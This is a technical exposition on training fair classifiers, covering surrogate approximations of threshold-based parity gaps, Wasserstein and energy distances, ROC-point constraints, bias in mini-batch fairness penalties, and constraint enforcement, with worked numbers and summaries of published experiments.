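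With $s=50$ and 20 grid points, $(s+1)\Delta t$ is 2.55. The average gap can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. For example, the ramp's slope at $s=50$ is nonzero only for thresholds less than 0.02 below a person's score. On a grid running from 0.025 to 0.975 in steps of 0.05, the nearest threshold below each of the eight scores is 0.025 away. All eight gradients are therefore zero, just as they are with the hard penalty.

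The sigmoid works much better because it is a quarter as steep as the bound allows and has long tails. On the same grid, the gradient of the Wasserstein-1 penalty for each applicant is 98.8% of the correct value. At $s=200$ it drops to 13%, while an applicant whose score fell exactly on a grid point would get 2.5 times the correct gradient. The limit on $s\,\Delta t$ therefore depends on the surrogate. A value of 2.5 is fine for this sigmoid but too large for the ramp, and 10 is too large for both.

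In their experiments, Franks and Miroshnikov stayed well within these limits, using a sigmoid at $s=20$ and a spacing of $1/129$, so $s\,\Delta t$ was about 0.16. They note that the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring grid values with straight lines, reduces the error to order $((s+1)\Delta t)^2$. This smaller error requires the cost and the surrogate to be twice differentiable, which excludes the absolute value and the ramp. The rule also helps only when $(s+1)\Delta t$ is below 1, since squaring a larger number makes the bound worse.

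### Pairwise score differences

The squared gap needs neither a grid nor a surrogate. Let $F_\mu(z)$ be the chance that a threshold drawn from $\mu$ falls below $z$, which is the chance that an applicant with score $z$ gets approved. Twice the average squared gap then equals the *energy distance* between the two groups' approval chances:

$$\frac{2}{m_A m_B}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in B}|u_i-u_j|-\frac{1}{m_A^2}\sum_{i,i'\in A}|u_i-u_{i'}|-\frac{1}{m_B^2}\sum_{j,j'\in B}|u_j-u_{j'}|,$$

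where $u_i=F_\mu(f(x_i))$. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, $u_i$ is simply the score.

For the first eight applicants, the 16 differences between a member of A and a member of B add up to 4.7, an average of 0.29375. The average difference within a group, counting each person's zero difference from themselves, is 0.2375 for A and 0.23125 for B. The energy distance is therefore

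$$2\times0.29375-0.2375-0.23125=0.11875.$$

This is twice the Cramér distance of 0.059375, as it should be.

Gradient descent on the energy distance pulls each score towards the other group's scores and pushes it away from those of its own group. For B's applicant at 0.45, three of A's scores are higher and one is lower, which contributes $-0.25$ to the slope. Within B, one score is higher and two are lower, which contributes $-0.125$. The total, $-0.375$, is twice the slope found earlier for the Cramér distance.

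The same formula also works for a lender whose threshold will fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The approval chance is 0 for scores up to 0.4, rises in a straight line between 0.4 and 0.6, and is 1 for scores of 0.6 or more. Group A's chances are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and group B's are 1, 0.25, 0 and 0. The energy distance is 0.40625, again exactly twice the average squared gap over those thresholds.

The energy form doesn't need a smoothed step because uncertainty about the threshold already smooths the metric. The formula gives the exact metric for the sample if that uncertainty is real, but it is a surrogate if the developer already knows the threshold and only treats it as uncertain.

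Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation. With 1,024 people in each group, as in Franks and Miroshnikov's training steps, there are about 2.1 million distinct pairs, while a grid of 129 thresholds needs about 264,000 surrogate values. Sorting avoids most of this work, because a person's position in the sorted list gives the number of people above and below them, and we can compute the sum of differences from those counts. The more serious restriction is that the identity applies only to the squared gap, so we can't use it to compute the Wasserstein-1 distance or a ratio.

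### Gradients from matched scores

The Wasserstein-1 distance also needs no surrogate, because pairing the groups' scores in rank order gives it a gradient. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) extends this to groups of different sizes by splitting each person's weight into fractions that can be paired separately.

Suppose group A has two members with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and group B has three with 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each member of A carries a weight of 1/2 and each member of B a weight of 1/3. Matching from the top, A's 0.8 uses up all of B's 0.7 and half of B's 0.5. A's 0.4 takes the other half of 0.5 and all of 0.3. The distance is

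$$\tfrac13(0.1)+\tfrac16(0.3)+\tfrac16(0.1)+\tfrac13(0.1)\approx0.133.$$

The table of matched weights is called the *optimal coupling*. Jiang and colleagues show that a developer can treat it as fixed when computing the gradient. Because the coupling already minimises the total distance, the changes in it caused by a small change in the scores have no first-order effect on that distance. The slope for each person is then the sum of their matched weights, positive for partners below them and negative for partners above. The slope is $+1/2$ for A's 0.8 and zero for B's 0.5, because the weights above and below B's 0.5 cancel.

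The coupling has at most as many nonzero entries as there are people in the two groups together, so sorting is the slowest part. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of people, and a step took about 0.02 seconds in the reported experiments.

When every member of A outscores their partner in B, as with the first eight applicants, the Wasserstein-1 distance equals the difference between the group averages, and its gradient matches that of the linear surrogate. The gradients differ when A's member scores higher in some pairs and lower in others. In the second set of eight people, one very high score in B cancelled three rejections and made the linear gap zero. The absolute rank-order differences are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.2.

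Jiang and colleagues also prove that the distance equals the expected share of decisions that would flip if one group's scores moved as little as possible overall to match the other's distribution, and the lender then picked a threshold at random. For more than two groups, they pull each group's scores towards a central distribution, the *barycenter*, which minimizes the expected number of flipped decisions.

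They tested logistic regression on four data sets and measured the average gap over 100 thresholds, summed over all pairs of groups. On Adult, with four groups defined by race and gender, the penalty reduced this total from 0.806 to 0.044, while the error rate at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 14.2% to 19.9%. A version that did not use race or gender as inputs reached 0.023 with an error of 23.0%. Only about 24% of people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so a model that always predicted the lower income would have almost the same error. On the German credit and community crime data, the gap at 0.5 was exactly zero and the error was about 31%. Only the top 30% of communities in the crime data count as high-crime, so one would expect this result from a model that gives nearly every community the same answer.

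Jiang and colleagues chose their settings for fairness alone, which explains some of the lost accuracy. Their experiments therefore show that the gradient can bring the score distributions together, but are weaker evidence of how to do so with the least loss of accuracy. One baseline constrained approvals at 21 thresholds, using the hinge as a surrogate, and on Adult it left a total gap of 0.203 with an error of 21.9%. The Wasserstein penalty did better on both, with a gap of 0.044 and an error of 19.9%, but it trained for up to 80,000 steps, while the baseline trained for only 50 and had some slack in its constraints.

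Correcting only one threshold can widen the overall gap between groups. On the bank data, another baseline shifted each age group's scores to equalise approvals at a threshold of 0.5. The disparity at that threshold fell from 0.135 to 0.018, but the total average gap rose from 0.61 to 1.057.

### Squared distances between matched scores

The Wasserstein-1 gradient has the same size whether matched scores are 0.3 apart or 0.003 apart, and it changes sign when they cross. Scores can therefore keep jumping past each other near the end of training. Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019), in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, penalise the squared *Wasserstein-2 distance*, which averages the squared differences between matched scores:

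$$W_2^2=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(a_{(i)}-b_{(i)}\big)^2$$

for groups of equal size. For the first eight applicants it is 0.0306. The slope for each person is $2/m$ times the difference from their partner, so it fades as the two scores meet. B's applicant at 0.45, who is 0.25 below their partner, has a slope of $-0.125$, while those who are 0.1 below have $-0.05$.

The Wasserstein-2 distance squares differences in scores rather than gaps in approval rates. It is not an average of costs at individual thresholds, so it does not belong to Franks and Miroshnikov's family of metrics. But it is never smaller than the Wasserstein-1 distance, so reducing it also limits the average parity gap.

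Risser and colleagues developed a method for neural networks that train on small batches. Before each batch, it tabulates both groups' CDFs on a grid of scores, using the whole training set or a large random sample. For each person in the batch, it looks up their rank in their own group and finds the score with that rank in the other group. The gradient is proportional to the difference between the two scores. The lookups are quick, but tabulating the CDFs requires scores for far more people than the batch contains.

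They argue that the exact derivative is unavailable because empirical CDFs jump, but the formula with sorted scores has one almost everywhere. That derivative gives everyone in a group the same weight, whereas their approximation divides by the number of people in a nearby grid cell, so someone in a sparse range of scores gets more weight.

On Adult, the penalty raised the adverse impact ratio of a neural network's decisions from 0.37 to 0.68, which still fails the four-fifths rule, and reduced accuracy from 82% to 78%. Logistic regression with a Wasserstein-1 penalty reached a ratio of 0.94, but its accuracy was only 65%. These are single results from different models, so they don't show which distance offers the better trade-off.

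A more controlled test used handwritten digits. The task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and the only difference between the two groups was that one group's images were upside down. Risser and colleagues then mislabelled 65% of the sevens in the upside-down group's training data. Adding a penalty raised the ratio on correctly labelled test images from 0.86 to 0.96 and barely changed accuracy, which went from 92% to 93% for one group and from 96% to 95% for the other. The penalty worked well here because the groups had the same distribution of digits, so the disparity came entirely from the bad labels. Larger penalties soon made the model useless.

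### Constraints on ROC curves between groups

Distances between scores depend on the scores' scale, and some lenders care only about who ranks above whom. They can require equal AUCs, for example so that creditworthy people in either group have the same chance of outranking someone who would default. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) shows why equal AUCs are not enough.

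In their example, a bank's scores satisfy that condition exactly. Creditworthy members of one group mostly score above 0.8, with a few low scores, while those in the other group have scores spread from about 0.6 to 1. At a threshold of 0.85, the bank rejects 30% of creditworthy applicants in the first group and 60% in the second. Equal areas guarantee only that continuous ROC curves cross somewhere, so the curves can still be far apart at most points. Here they cross at a threshold of 0.72, where the bank would also approve about 25% of the applicants who default.

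Vogel and colleagues instead constrain particular points on a ROC curve that compares the two groups. Take the threshold that approves a share $\alpha$ of creditworthy people in one group, and let $\mathrm{ROC}(\alpha)$ be the share of creditworthy people that it approves in the other. The constraint is that

$$\Delta(\alpha)=\mathrm{ROC}(\alpha)-\alpha$$

should be close to zero. A second curve does the same for people who would default. If both differences were zero for every $\alpha$, any threshold would treat the groups alike, but that requirement may ruin the ranking. A bank can instead choose a few values of $\alpha$ in the range where it expects to operate.

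The chosen points also control the points between them, provided that the score distributions have no flat or very steep parts. If $|\Delta|$ is at most $\epsilon$ at each chosen point and the score densities lie between $b$ and $B$, then $|\Delta|$ elsewhere is at most

$$\epsilon+\frac{B+b}{2b}\times\text{largest spacing between points}.$$

This guarantee is loose. With points 1/8 apart and densities that vary by a factor of three, it allows a difference of 0.25 even when $\epsilon$ is zero.

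To train with these constraints, Vogel and colleagues replace every indicator with a plain sigmoid, both in the group rates and in the pairwise comparisons that make up the AUC. The threshold for a given $\alpha$ moves as the scores change, so the algorithm adjusts it during training. Every 50 steps, it measures both groups' hard rates on validation data. If the rates are close to each other but far from $\alpha$, it moves the threshold by 0.001. Otherwise, it changes the constraint's signed weight, which lies between −1 and 1, by 0.01 to narrow the gap between the groups' rates.

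Their surrogate is very soft. They standardise the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and use a sharpness of 1, so someone a full standard deviation above the threshold counts as only 0.73 of an approval. The regular checks partly compensate, because the sign of the penalty depends on the real decisions, not the relaxed ones. Standardising was also necessary in practice, because without it the scores drifted until everyone was on the same side of the threshold, which satisfies the constraint trivially.

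The table gives their test results for neural networks. "Positives" are people with the outcome the model predicts, such as a high income or reoffending. The last four columns give $|\Delta|$ at the two constrained points.

| Data | Constraint | AUC | Negatives, 1/8 | Negatives, 1/4 | Positives, 1/8 | Positives, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | none | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
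| Adult | AUC | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Adult | ROC points | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| COMPAS | none | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS | AUC | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS | ROC points | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bank | none | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Bank | AUC | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Bank | ROC points | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

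On Adult and COMPAS, the ROC constraints nearly removed the differences and slightly reduced ranking accuracy. On Adult, the AUC constraint reduced the difference for people with low incomes but more than doubled it for people with high incomes at $\alpha=1/4$.

The results on the bank data are less encouraging. Vogel and colleagues say the ROC constraints also equalised the distributions at high scores there, but the difference for positives at $\alpha=1/4$ rose from 0.04 without the constraints to 0.21 with them. At that difference, a threshold that approves 25% of positives in one group would approve either 46% or 4% in the other. The smaller age group makes up only a few per cent of the data, so chance may explain some of the increase.

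### Choosing a method

In the table below, $m$ is the number of people used in a step and $T$ the number of thresholds.

| Method | What it covers | Work per step | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled thresholds | Any continuous cost, any weights on thresholds | $T\times m$ | Smoothing, plus noise of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
| Fixed grid | Any continuous cost, smoothly varying weights | $T\times m$ | Smoothing, plus an error of order $(s+1)\Delta t$ |
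| Energy form | Squared gap only | $m^2$, or about $m\log m$ with sorting | None for the sample |
| Coupling (Jiang and colleagues) | Wasserstein-1 | About $m\log m$ | None for the sample |
| Quantile lookup (Risser and colleagues) | Wasserstein-2 | Scores for a large sample, then a quick lookup per person | Grid and altered weights |
| ROC points (Vogel and colleagues) | Gaps at chosen approval rates | $m$ per point, plus regular validation checks | Soft surrogate, gaps between points |

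If all thresholds matter equally, there is little reason to smooth the metric, because sorting gives the exact Wasserstein-1 or Cramér distance for the sample, with no sharpness to tune. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) prove in *Metrizing Fairness* that the squared gap also allows unbiased gradient estimates, a further advantage when each training step uses only a small sample.

The relaxed estimators are worth their extra error when a developer needs a different loss function, such as a ratio over a limited range of thresholds, or wants to compare several metrics using the same code. For a lender who approves a fixed share of applicants, ROC points fit the decision better than any distance between scores.

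None of these methods directly minimises the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap at any threshold. Averaging a higher power of the gap comes closer, because the largest gaps then dominate the average. For the first eight applicants, averaging the tenth power of the gap and taking the tenth root gives 0.41, compared with a largest gap of 0.5. However, the gradient then comes almost entirely from the few people whose scores border the thresholds where the gap is largest.

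## Estimating the penalty from mini-batches

With a million loan records and a large neural network, computing the gradient from every record at each step is too slow, so developers usually estimate it from a *mini-batch*, a small random sample drawn anew at each step. These estimates are noisy, but if they are *unbiased*, meaning that their average over all possible batches equals the true gradient, the errors largely cancel over many steps. Estimates of the prediction loss's gradient are unbiased because the loss is an average over people. Estimates for many fairness penalties are biased, even when the penalty has a usable gradient everywhere.

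### Signed, absolute and squared gaps

The signed relaxed gap is group A's average surrogate value minus group B's. Each group's average in a batch is an unbiased estimate of the average for the whole group, so the difference between the two is unbiased too. Khatti and colleagues prove this for the value of the gap when batches have a fixed number of people from each group. The gap's gradient is also unbiased under mild conditions on the surrogate and the model. The number of people from each group can vary between batches without causing bias, as long as neither group is missing.

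Minimising the signed gap would push it past zero until the model favoured B, so the usual penalty is its absolute value or its square. The theorem covers neither, including the squared gap that Khatti's group use as a penalty. It does cover the four-fifths rule in the form they use as a constraint in the same paper, because 0.8 times one group's rate minus the other's is still a difference of averages.

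Suppose a model approves exactly half of group A and half of group B, so the true gap is zero, and the surrogate is sharp enough to match the model's decisions. One batch with 16 people from each group may contain nine approvals from A and seven from B, a gap of 0.125, and another may contain the reverse. The signed gaps average to zero over many batches, but their absolute values and squares don't, because they are never negative and can't cancel.

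| People per group | Mean signed gap | Mean absolute gap | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.031 |
| 128 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.0005 |

For the squared gap there is an exact formula. If $G$ is the true gap, $\hat G$ the gap in a batch, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ the variances of the surrogate values within each group, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat G^2\big]=G^2+\frac{V_A}{m_A}+\frac{V_B}{m_B},$$

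where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the numbers of people in the batch. In the example both variances are 0.25, so the extra amount is $2\times0.25/16=0.031$.

The extra amount affects training as well as the logged penalty, because the variances depend on the model's parameters. Gradient descent reduces them along with the gap, so a small-batch penalty favours nearly constant models. Training can reduce the variances by moving everyone's score towards the same value, or by approving nearly everyone or nearly no one. If the model approved 10% of each group instead of half, the extra amount would fall from 0.031 to 0.011, although the true gap is zero in both cases. For a model that approves a quarter of each group, the extra amount pushes both rates down about as strongly as a real gap of 0.016 would push them together.

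The gradient of the absolute gap takes its direction from the sign of the gap in the batch. If the true positive rates are 0.525 and 0.475, that sign is wrong in about a third of batches with 16 people per group, and those batches push the rates further apart. Averaged over all batches, the push towards parity is only about 22% as strong as it should be. With rates of 0.75 and 0.25, the sign is almost always right, so the bias matters most late in training, when the gap is small.

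Metrics that cover every threshold have the same problem. If both groups' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true Wasserstein-1 distance is zero, but the average distance in batches with 16 people per group is about 0.11. Drawing the thresholds at random, as Franks and Miroshnikov do in one of their estimators, adds noise but no bias of this kind, because the metric averages over thresholds after taking the absolute value or the square. Sampling people does add bias because the metric averages over them before that step.

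### Small groups and unknown groups

In the bank marketing data, the smaller age group makes up 4.8% of the clients. About 21% of random batches of 32 contain nobody from that group, which leaves the gap undefined. In PyTorch, the average of an empty group is "not a number", which can spread through the gradient to every parameter in a single step. Empty groups are more common with equal opportunity because it includes only people with a good outcome.

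Bendekgey and Sudderth avoid the problem by dividing by each group's share of the whole data set instead of its share of the batch. If the shares are $p_A$ and $p_B$, each member of A contributes $\phi(z)/p_A$ to the penalty, each member of B contributes $-\phi(z)/p_B$, and the developer averages these contributions over the batch. A batch without members of B contributes nothing for that group, but other batches offset this on average, so the estimate is unbiased for ordinary random batches. It can still be very noisy. With three approved clients from the smaller age group in a batch of 32, the estimate of that group's positive rate would be 195%.

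This works for them because they penalise the signed gap, with a direction fixed in advance. It also requires a metric that is a sum over people with known weights. They point out that it fails for predictive parity, which compares how often the model's positive predictions are correct in each group. Its denominator is the number of positive predictions, which changes with the model. The method also fails for mutual information, a measure of how much the predictions reveal about a person's group.

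The same sum works when some people's group is unknown. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained one model on Yelp reviews and inferred reviewers' gender from their first names where they could. Reviews without an inferred gender counted towards the prediction loss but not the penalty. The estimate is then unbiased for the gap among people whose group is known. The gap among all reviewers may be different if those with ambiguous names write differently from the rest.

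### Fixed numbers and separate batches

A developer with a stored data set can draw a fixed number of people from each group, so that every batch includes both. When the groups have similar variances, equal numbers give the smallest bias for a given batch size. The bias adds 0.031 to the squared gap when a batch has 16 people from each group, and 0.133 when it has 30 from one and 2 from the other, roughly the proportions in the bank data.

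A balanced batch greatly overrepresents the smaller group, so using it for the prediction loss would train the model for the wrong population. At each step, Franks and Miroshnikov's algorithm samples the whole data set for the prediction loss and samples each group separately for the fairness metric. The fairness samples can then be much larger. They used 1,024 people per group, which makes the extra squared gap 0.0005. The bias in the absolute gap shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the number of people.

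Their method can use large fairness samples with little computation because it adjusts a finished model. Before training starts, it computes that model's scores and the functions for correcting them once, and each training step only recombines the stored numbers. In a neural network trained from scratch, each extra person in the sample requires another pass through the whole network.

### Estimating the gap and its gradient from different people

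The gradient of the squared gap is $2G\,\nabla G$. Ordinary mini-batch training estimates $G$ and $\nabla G$ from the same people, so their errors are correlated, which biases the gradient estimate. Estimating the two factors from different people removes this bias.

One way is to keep a running average of the gap over earlier batches, for example nine-tenths of the old average plus one-tenth of the latest gap. The step then multiplies the old average by the current batch's estimate of $\nabla G$. With these weights, the average is about as precise as a single batch 19 times as large, with almost no extra computation. But the earlier gaps come from earlier versions of the model, so the average lags when the model changes quickly. Risser's group similarly separated the factors by looking up each person's target score in tables built from a much larger sample.

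*Compositional gradient methods* develop this idea for any function of an average. They alternate between updating a running estimate of the inner average and using that estimate to update the parameters. *Stochastic Compositional Gradient Descent under Compositional Constraints* (Thomdapu, Harshvardhan and Rajawat, 2020) extends them to problems that also have constraints of this form. In one of its examples, a fair classifier learns from a stream of applicants, and the groups' shares aren't known in advance. The shares appear in the denominator of the parity gap, so even the signed gap is then a nonlinear function of averages, and Bendekgey and Sudderth's weights are not available.

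Thomdapu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the best model that meets the constraints. The number of samples it needs to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. The best previous guarantee for such constrained problems implied about 1,400 times as many. The proof requires the objective and constraints to be convex, which excludes neural networks and, in general, sigmoid surrogates.

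Another way to separate the factors is to draw two independent batches and multiply their signed gaps, $\hat G_1\hat G_2$. Because the errors are independent, the average product is exactly $G^2$, and its gradient is also unbiased. Both gaps are computed with the current model, so neither estimate lags behind it. A single product can be negative even though it estimates a square. This is necessary for the estimates to average to zero when the true gap is zero.

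Multiplying the gaps from two halves of a batch gives a noisier estimate than squaring the full batch's gap, although the square is biased. When the true gap is zero, both approval rates are 0.5, and 16 people per group are split into two halves of eight, the product has a standard deviation of 0.063, compared with about 0.044 for the square. Averaging the product over every possible split would use the same people more efficiently than relying on one arbitrary split.

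### Unbiased penalties from pairs of people

In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener and colleagues build a training method on this kind of averaging. They first prove that the bias is general. Many distances between groups are *integral probability metrics*, meaning the largest difference between the two groups' averages of a function of the score, over a whole family of functions. Step functions give the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, and functions whose slope never exceeds 1 give the Wasserstein-1 distance. In a small sample, some function in the family will happen to fit the noise, which inflates the estimate. On average, the estimate is always at least the true value, and it is strictly above it when the groups have the same distribution and the scores vary at all.

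They find an exception in the squares of distances called *maximum mean discrepancies*. These use a kernel $K(z,z')$, which measures how similar two scores are. The squared distance is the average similarity within A, plus the average within B, minus twice the average between the groups. Rychener and colleagues estimate it from a batch with

$$\hat U=\frac{\sum_{i\ne i'\in A}K(z_i,z_{i'})}{m_A(m_A-1)}+\frac{\sum_{j\ne j'\in B}K(z_j,z_{j'})}{m_B(m_B-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in B}K(z_i,z_j)}{m_A m_B}.$$

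Statisticians call such an average over distinct pairs a *U-statistic*. It is unbiased because two different people are independent draws. Including each person's pair with themselves would bias it by making a group look more similar to itself than it is.

The kernel determines the metric. If $K(z,z')=\phi(z)\phi(z')$, the squared distance is the squared relaxed parity gap, so the method also works for a single threshold. The U-statistic then equals $\hat G^2$ minus an estimate of the extra variance. In the example with 16 people per group, the U-statistic's standard deviation is about 0.044, the same as that of the biased $\hat G^2$. The kernel $K(z,z')=-|z-z'|$ gives the energy distance, which Rychener and colleagues use in their experiments.

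The first eight applicants show how much self-pairs can matter. Their energy distance is 0.11875 when the average within each group includes everyone's zero difference from themselves. If the eight are only a batch from a larger population, the unbiased estimate leaves those zeros out. The average differences within the groups rise from 0.2375 and 0.23125 to 0.317 and 0.308, and the estimate becomes

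$$2\times0.29375-0.317-0.308\approx-0.0375.$$

The negative value means that the two groups' scores differ less than two random samples of four from the same distribution would on average. Franks and Miroshnikov's energy estimator includes the self-pairs, so it is never negative and is biased upward. With 1,024 people per group and similar scores, that bias would be only about 0.0006.

*Metrizing Fairness* gives no such construction for the Wasserstein-1 or Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. An absolute value or a maximum can't be written in terms of averages over pairs.

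### The correction to the prediction loss

The U-statistic needs at least two people from each group. At the bank's proportions, 54% of random batches of 32 have fewer than two people from the smaller group. When data arrive as a stream, Rychener and colleagues keep adding people until the batch reaches its target size and has at least two from each group.

This rule keeps the fairness estimate unbiased but biases the prediction loss. An extended batch always ends with a member of the scarce group, because the extension stops as soon as one is drawn. A plain average over the batch therefore gives the groups the wrong weights.

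The correction changes the weights only in extended batches. In an extended batch of $N$ people, each member of the more common group gets a weight of $1/(N-1)$, and each of the two members of the scarce group gets half of that. In a batch of 40, the 38 common members each get a weight of 1/39 and the two scarce members each get 1/78, so the scarce pair counts as one person. Rychener and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is unbiased. With suitable step sizes, training on the combined objective then converges, in expectation, to a point where the objective's gradient is zero. For a neural network, this point may not be the best possible model.

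With a stored data set, a developer can use a simpler method and fill each batch with a fixed number of people from each group, in proportion to the group's size. Rounding can matter for very small groups. A proportional batch of 32 would include 1.5 people from the bank's smaller group, so a developer who includes two has to reduce their weight in the prediction loss. The estimates are then unbiased for the metric on the training data, which is a sample from the population.

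### Experiments with biased and unbiased gradients

Rychener and colleagues trained the same networks with biased and unbiased gradients. In a synthetic regression task, the relation between features and outcome changed every 2,000 samples. With biased gradients and batches of 4, the test loss stopped improving after about 500 samples and stayed relatively high. Batches of 50 reduced the bias, and the loss was still falling after 4,000 samples, but learning was slow because each step required 50 new samples. With unbiased gradients and batches of 4, the networks learned quickly and reached a low final loss.

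They also predicted heroin use from survey data on 1,885 people, with race as the protected attribute. Without a penalty, accuracy was at least 80% and the largest gap at any threshold was about 0.2, regardless of batch size. The penalty narrowed the gap substantially and reduced accuracy slightly. The results depended heavily on batch size when the gradients were biased, but were nearly the same for every size when they were unbiased. Since only the gradient estimates and the batch construction changed, this is good evidence that the bias affects real training.

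Comparisons with other methods provide less evidence about the effect of bias. Rychener and colleagues scored each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against unfairness, where 1 is ideal. On Adult, their neural network scored 0.842, compared with 0.769 for the kernel density method of Cho's group, which uses biased mini-batch gradients. But the methods also differ in penalty and learning rate, and they used batches of 2,048 and 512, large enough for the bias to be small.

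A third method, by Oneto and colleagues, computed every gradient from the full training set and so had no mini-batch noise. It scored about the same as the unbiased mini-batch method on the three data sets where it ran, but it was much slower, taking 416 seconds instead of 7 on the drug data and 2,299 instead of 10 on COMPAS. It ran out of memory on Adult.

For equal opportunity, Rychener and colleagues raised the batch size on the two smaller data sets from 128 to 512 so that each group would have enough people with the relevant outcome. The drug data set has only about 1,400 people for training, so each step used more than a third of them. The implementation compares every pair of people in a batch, so its memory use grows with the square of the batch size.

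## Enforcing a limit on unfairness

A good gradient estimate lets training make a model fairer, but someone still has to decide how much fairer. They can do this indirectly by choosing a penalty weight, or directly by setting a hard constraint that training must meet, such as a parity gap of at most 0.05.

### What a penalty weight determines

Training with a series of weights and plotting each model's loss against its unfairness suits a lender who has no fixed limit and wants to see how much the loss rises as unfairness falls. A lender with a fixed limit would have to find a suitable weight by trial and error, because the weight sets how much extra loss is acceptable for a given cut in unfairness, not how unfair the final model will be. At $\omega=2$, a 0.01 cut in unfairness justifies up to 0.02 of extra loss, and the data and the model determine how far unfairness can fall before further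 cuts would add more loss than that.

For some limits, no weight $\omega$ selects the model with the lowest loss that meets the limit. Suppose a developer can choose among three models, with gaps $B$ of 0.20, 0.10 and 0 and losses $L$ of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.38. The total $L+\omega B$ is lowest for the first model when $\omega$ is below 0.4 and for the third when it is above 0.4. The total is never lowest for the middle model, although that model has the lower loss of the two that meet a limit of 0.10.

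Raising the weight should at least never increase the penalised measure. Let model 1 be the best at weight $\omega_1$ and model 2 the best at a larger weight $\omega_2$. Then

$$L_1+\omega_1B_1\le L_2+\omega_1B_2,\qquad L_2+\omega_2B_2\le L_1+\omega_2B_1,$$

and adding the two gives $(\omega_2-\omega_1)(B_2-B_1)\le0$, so $B_2\le B_1$. On the Law School data, however, Khatti and colleagues found that a larger weight sometimes left the model less fair. They blame optimisation problems that get harder as the weight grows. That is consistent with the argument above, which assumes that training finds the best model for each weight. The argument also covers only the relaxed measure, so the hard one could rise even if training were perfect.

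With several goals, the weights also interact. Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints mainly because a requirement of 80% recall in India means the same thing however many other requirements the model has.

### Multipliers and quadratic steps

The classical way to impose a constraint $c(\theta)\le0$ is to minimise $L(\theta)+\lambda c(\theta)$ while adjusting the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ during training:

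$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda\,c(\theta)\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ increases while the model's unfairness is above the limit. It decreases while the unfairness is below the limit, but never goes below zero. If the process converges, $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that suits the stated limit, so the developer doesn't have to search for one.

A limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the parity gap becomes two constraints, $G-\varepsilon\le0$ and $-G-\varepsilon\le0$, where $G$ is the signed gap. Mini-batches can provide unbiased estimates of the left-hand sides of both constraints, but not of the absolute or squared gap used in a penalty.

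*Sequential quadratic programming* (SQP), which Khatti's group use, works out the multiplier afresh at every step. It replaces the constraint with its straight-line approximation at the current model and looks for the step $d$ that minimises

$$\nabla L\cdot d+\frac{1}{2\eta}\|d\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+\nabla c\cdot d\le0.$$

If the ordinary gradient step $-\eta\nabla L$ satisfies the approximate constraint, the algorithm takes it. Otherwise the step is

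$$d=-\eta\,(\nabla L+y\,\nabla c),\qquad y=\frac{c/\eta-\nabla c\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla c\|^2},$$

which brings the approximated constraint exactly to its limit. Khatti's version rescales the squared length of the step with a matrix that adapts during training. With two constraints, it tries the possible combinations of binding limits and keeps the best feasible step. Both methods still need a slope for $c$, so the constraint has to be a relaxed one. As the sharpness experiments showed, a requested ratio then matches the achieved one only if the surrogate is steep enough.

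### What the limits cost on Adult and Law School

Khatti and colleagues required each group's approval rate to be at least 0.8 times the other's. They also tested a second limit, which they call equal impact, at the same level, both alone and together with the first. These are the accuracies on the training data.

| Limits at 0.8 | Adult | Law School |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 81.4% | 90.1% |
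| Equal impact | 84.6% | 89.9% |
| Both | 75.7% | 90.1% |
| Same answer for everyone | 75.6% | 89.1% |

In the paper's combined result on Adult, the model appears to predict "no" for almost everyone. Its accuracy is 69.3% for men and 88.8% for women, while always predicting "no" would score 69.1% and 88.8%, or 75.6% overall. The paper presents the result as evidence that the method can satisfy both limits with some loss of accuracy, but a model that always predicts "no" meets the ratio limit trivially. The training constraint is $0.8\,R_A-R_B\le0$ and its mirror image, and both hold when the two rates are zero.

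A developer can rule out this solution by adding a constraint that sets a minimum approval rate. Cotter and colleagues have also found that limits on differences are more reliable than limits on ratios, which training can sometimes satisfy in an unwanted way. For example, if each group's false positive rate may be at most 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the limit by raising every group's false positive rate.

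On Law School, the model met the 0.8 ratio with a little room to spare, so its high accuracy there is weak evidence of how much enforcing the ratio reduces accuracy. At 0.9, where the limit constrained the model, accuracy was still 89.9%.

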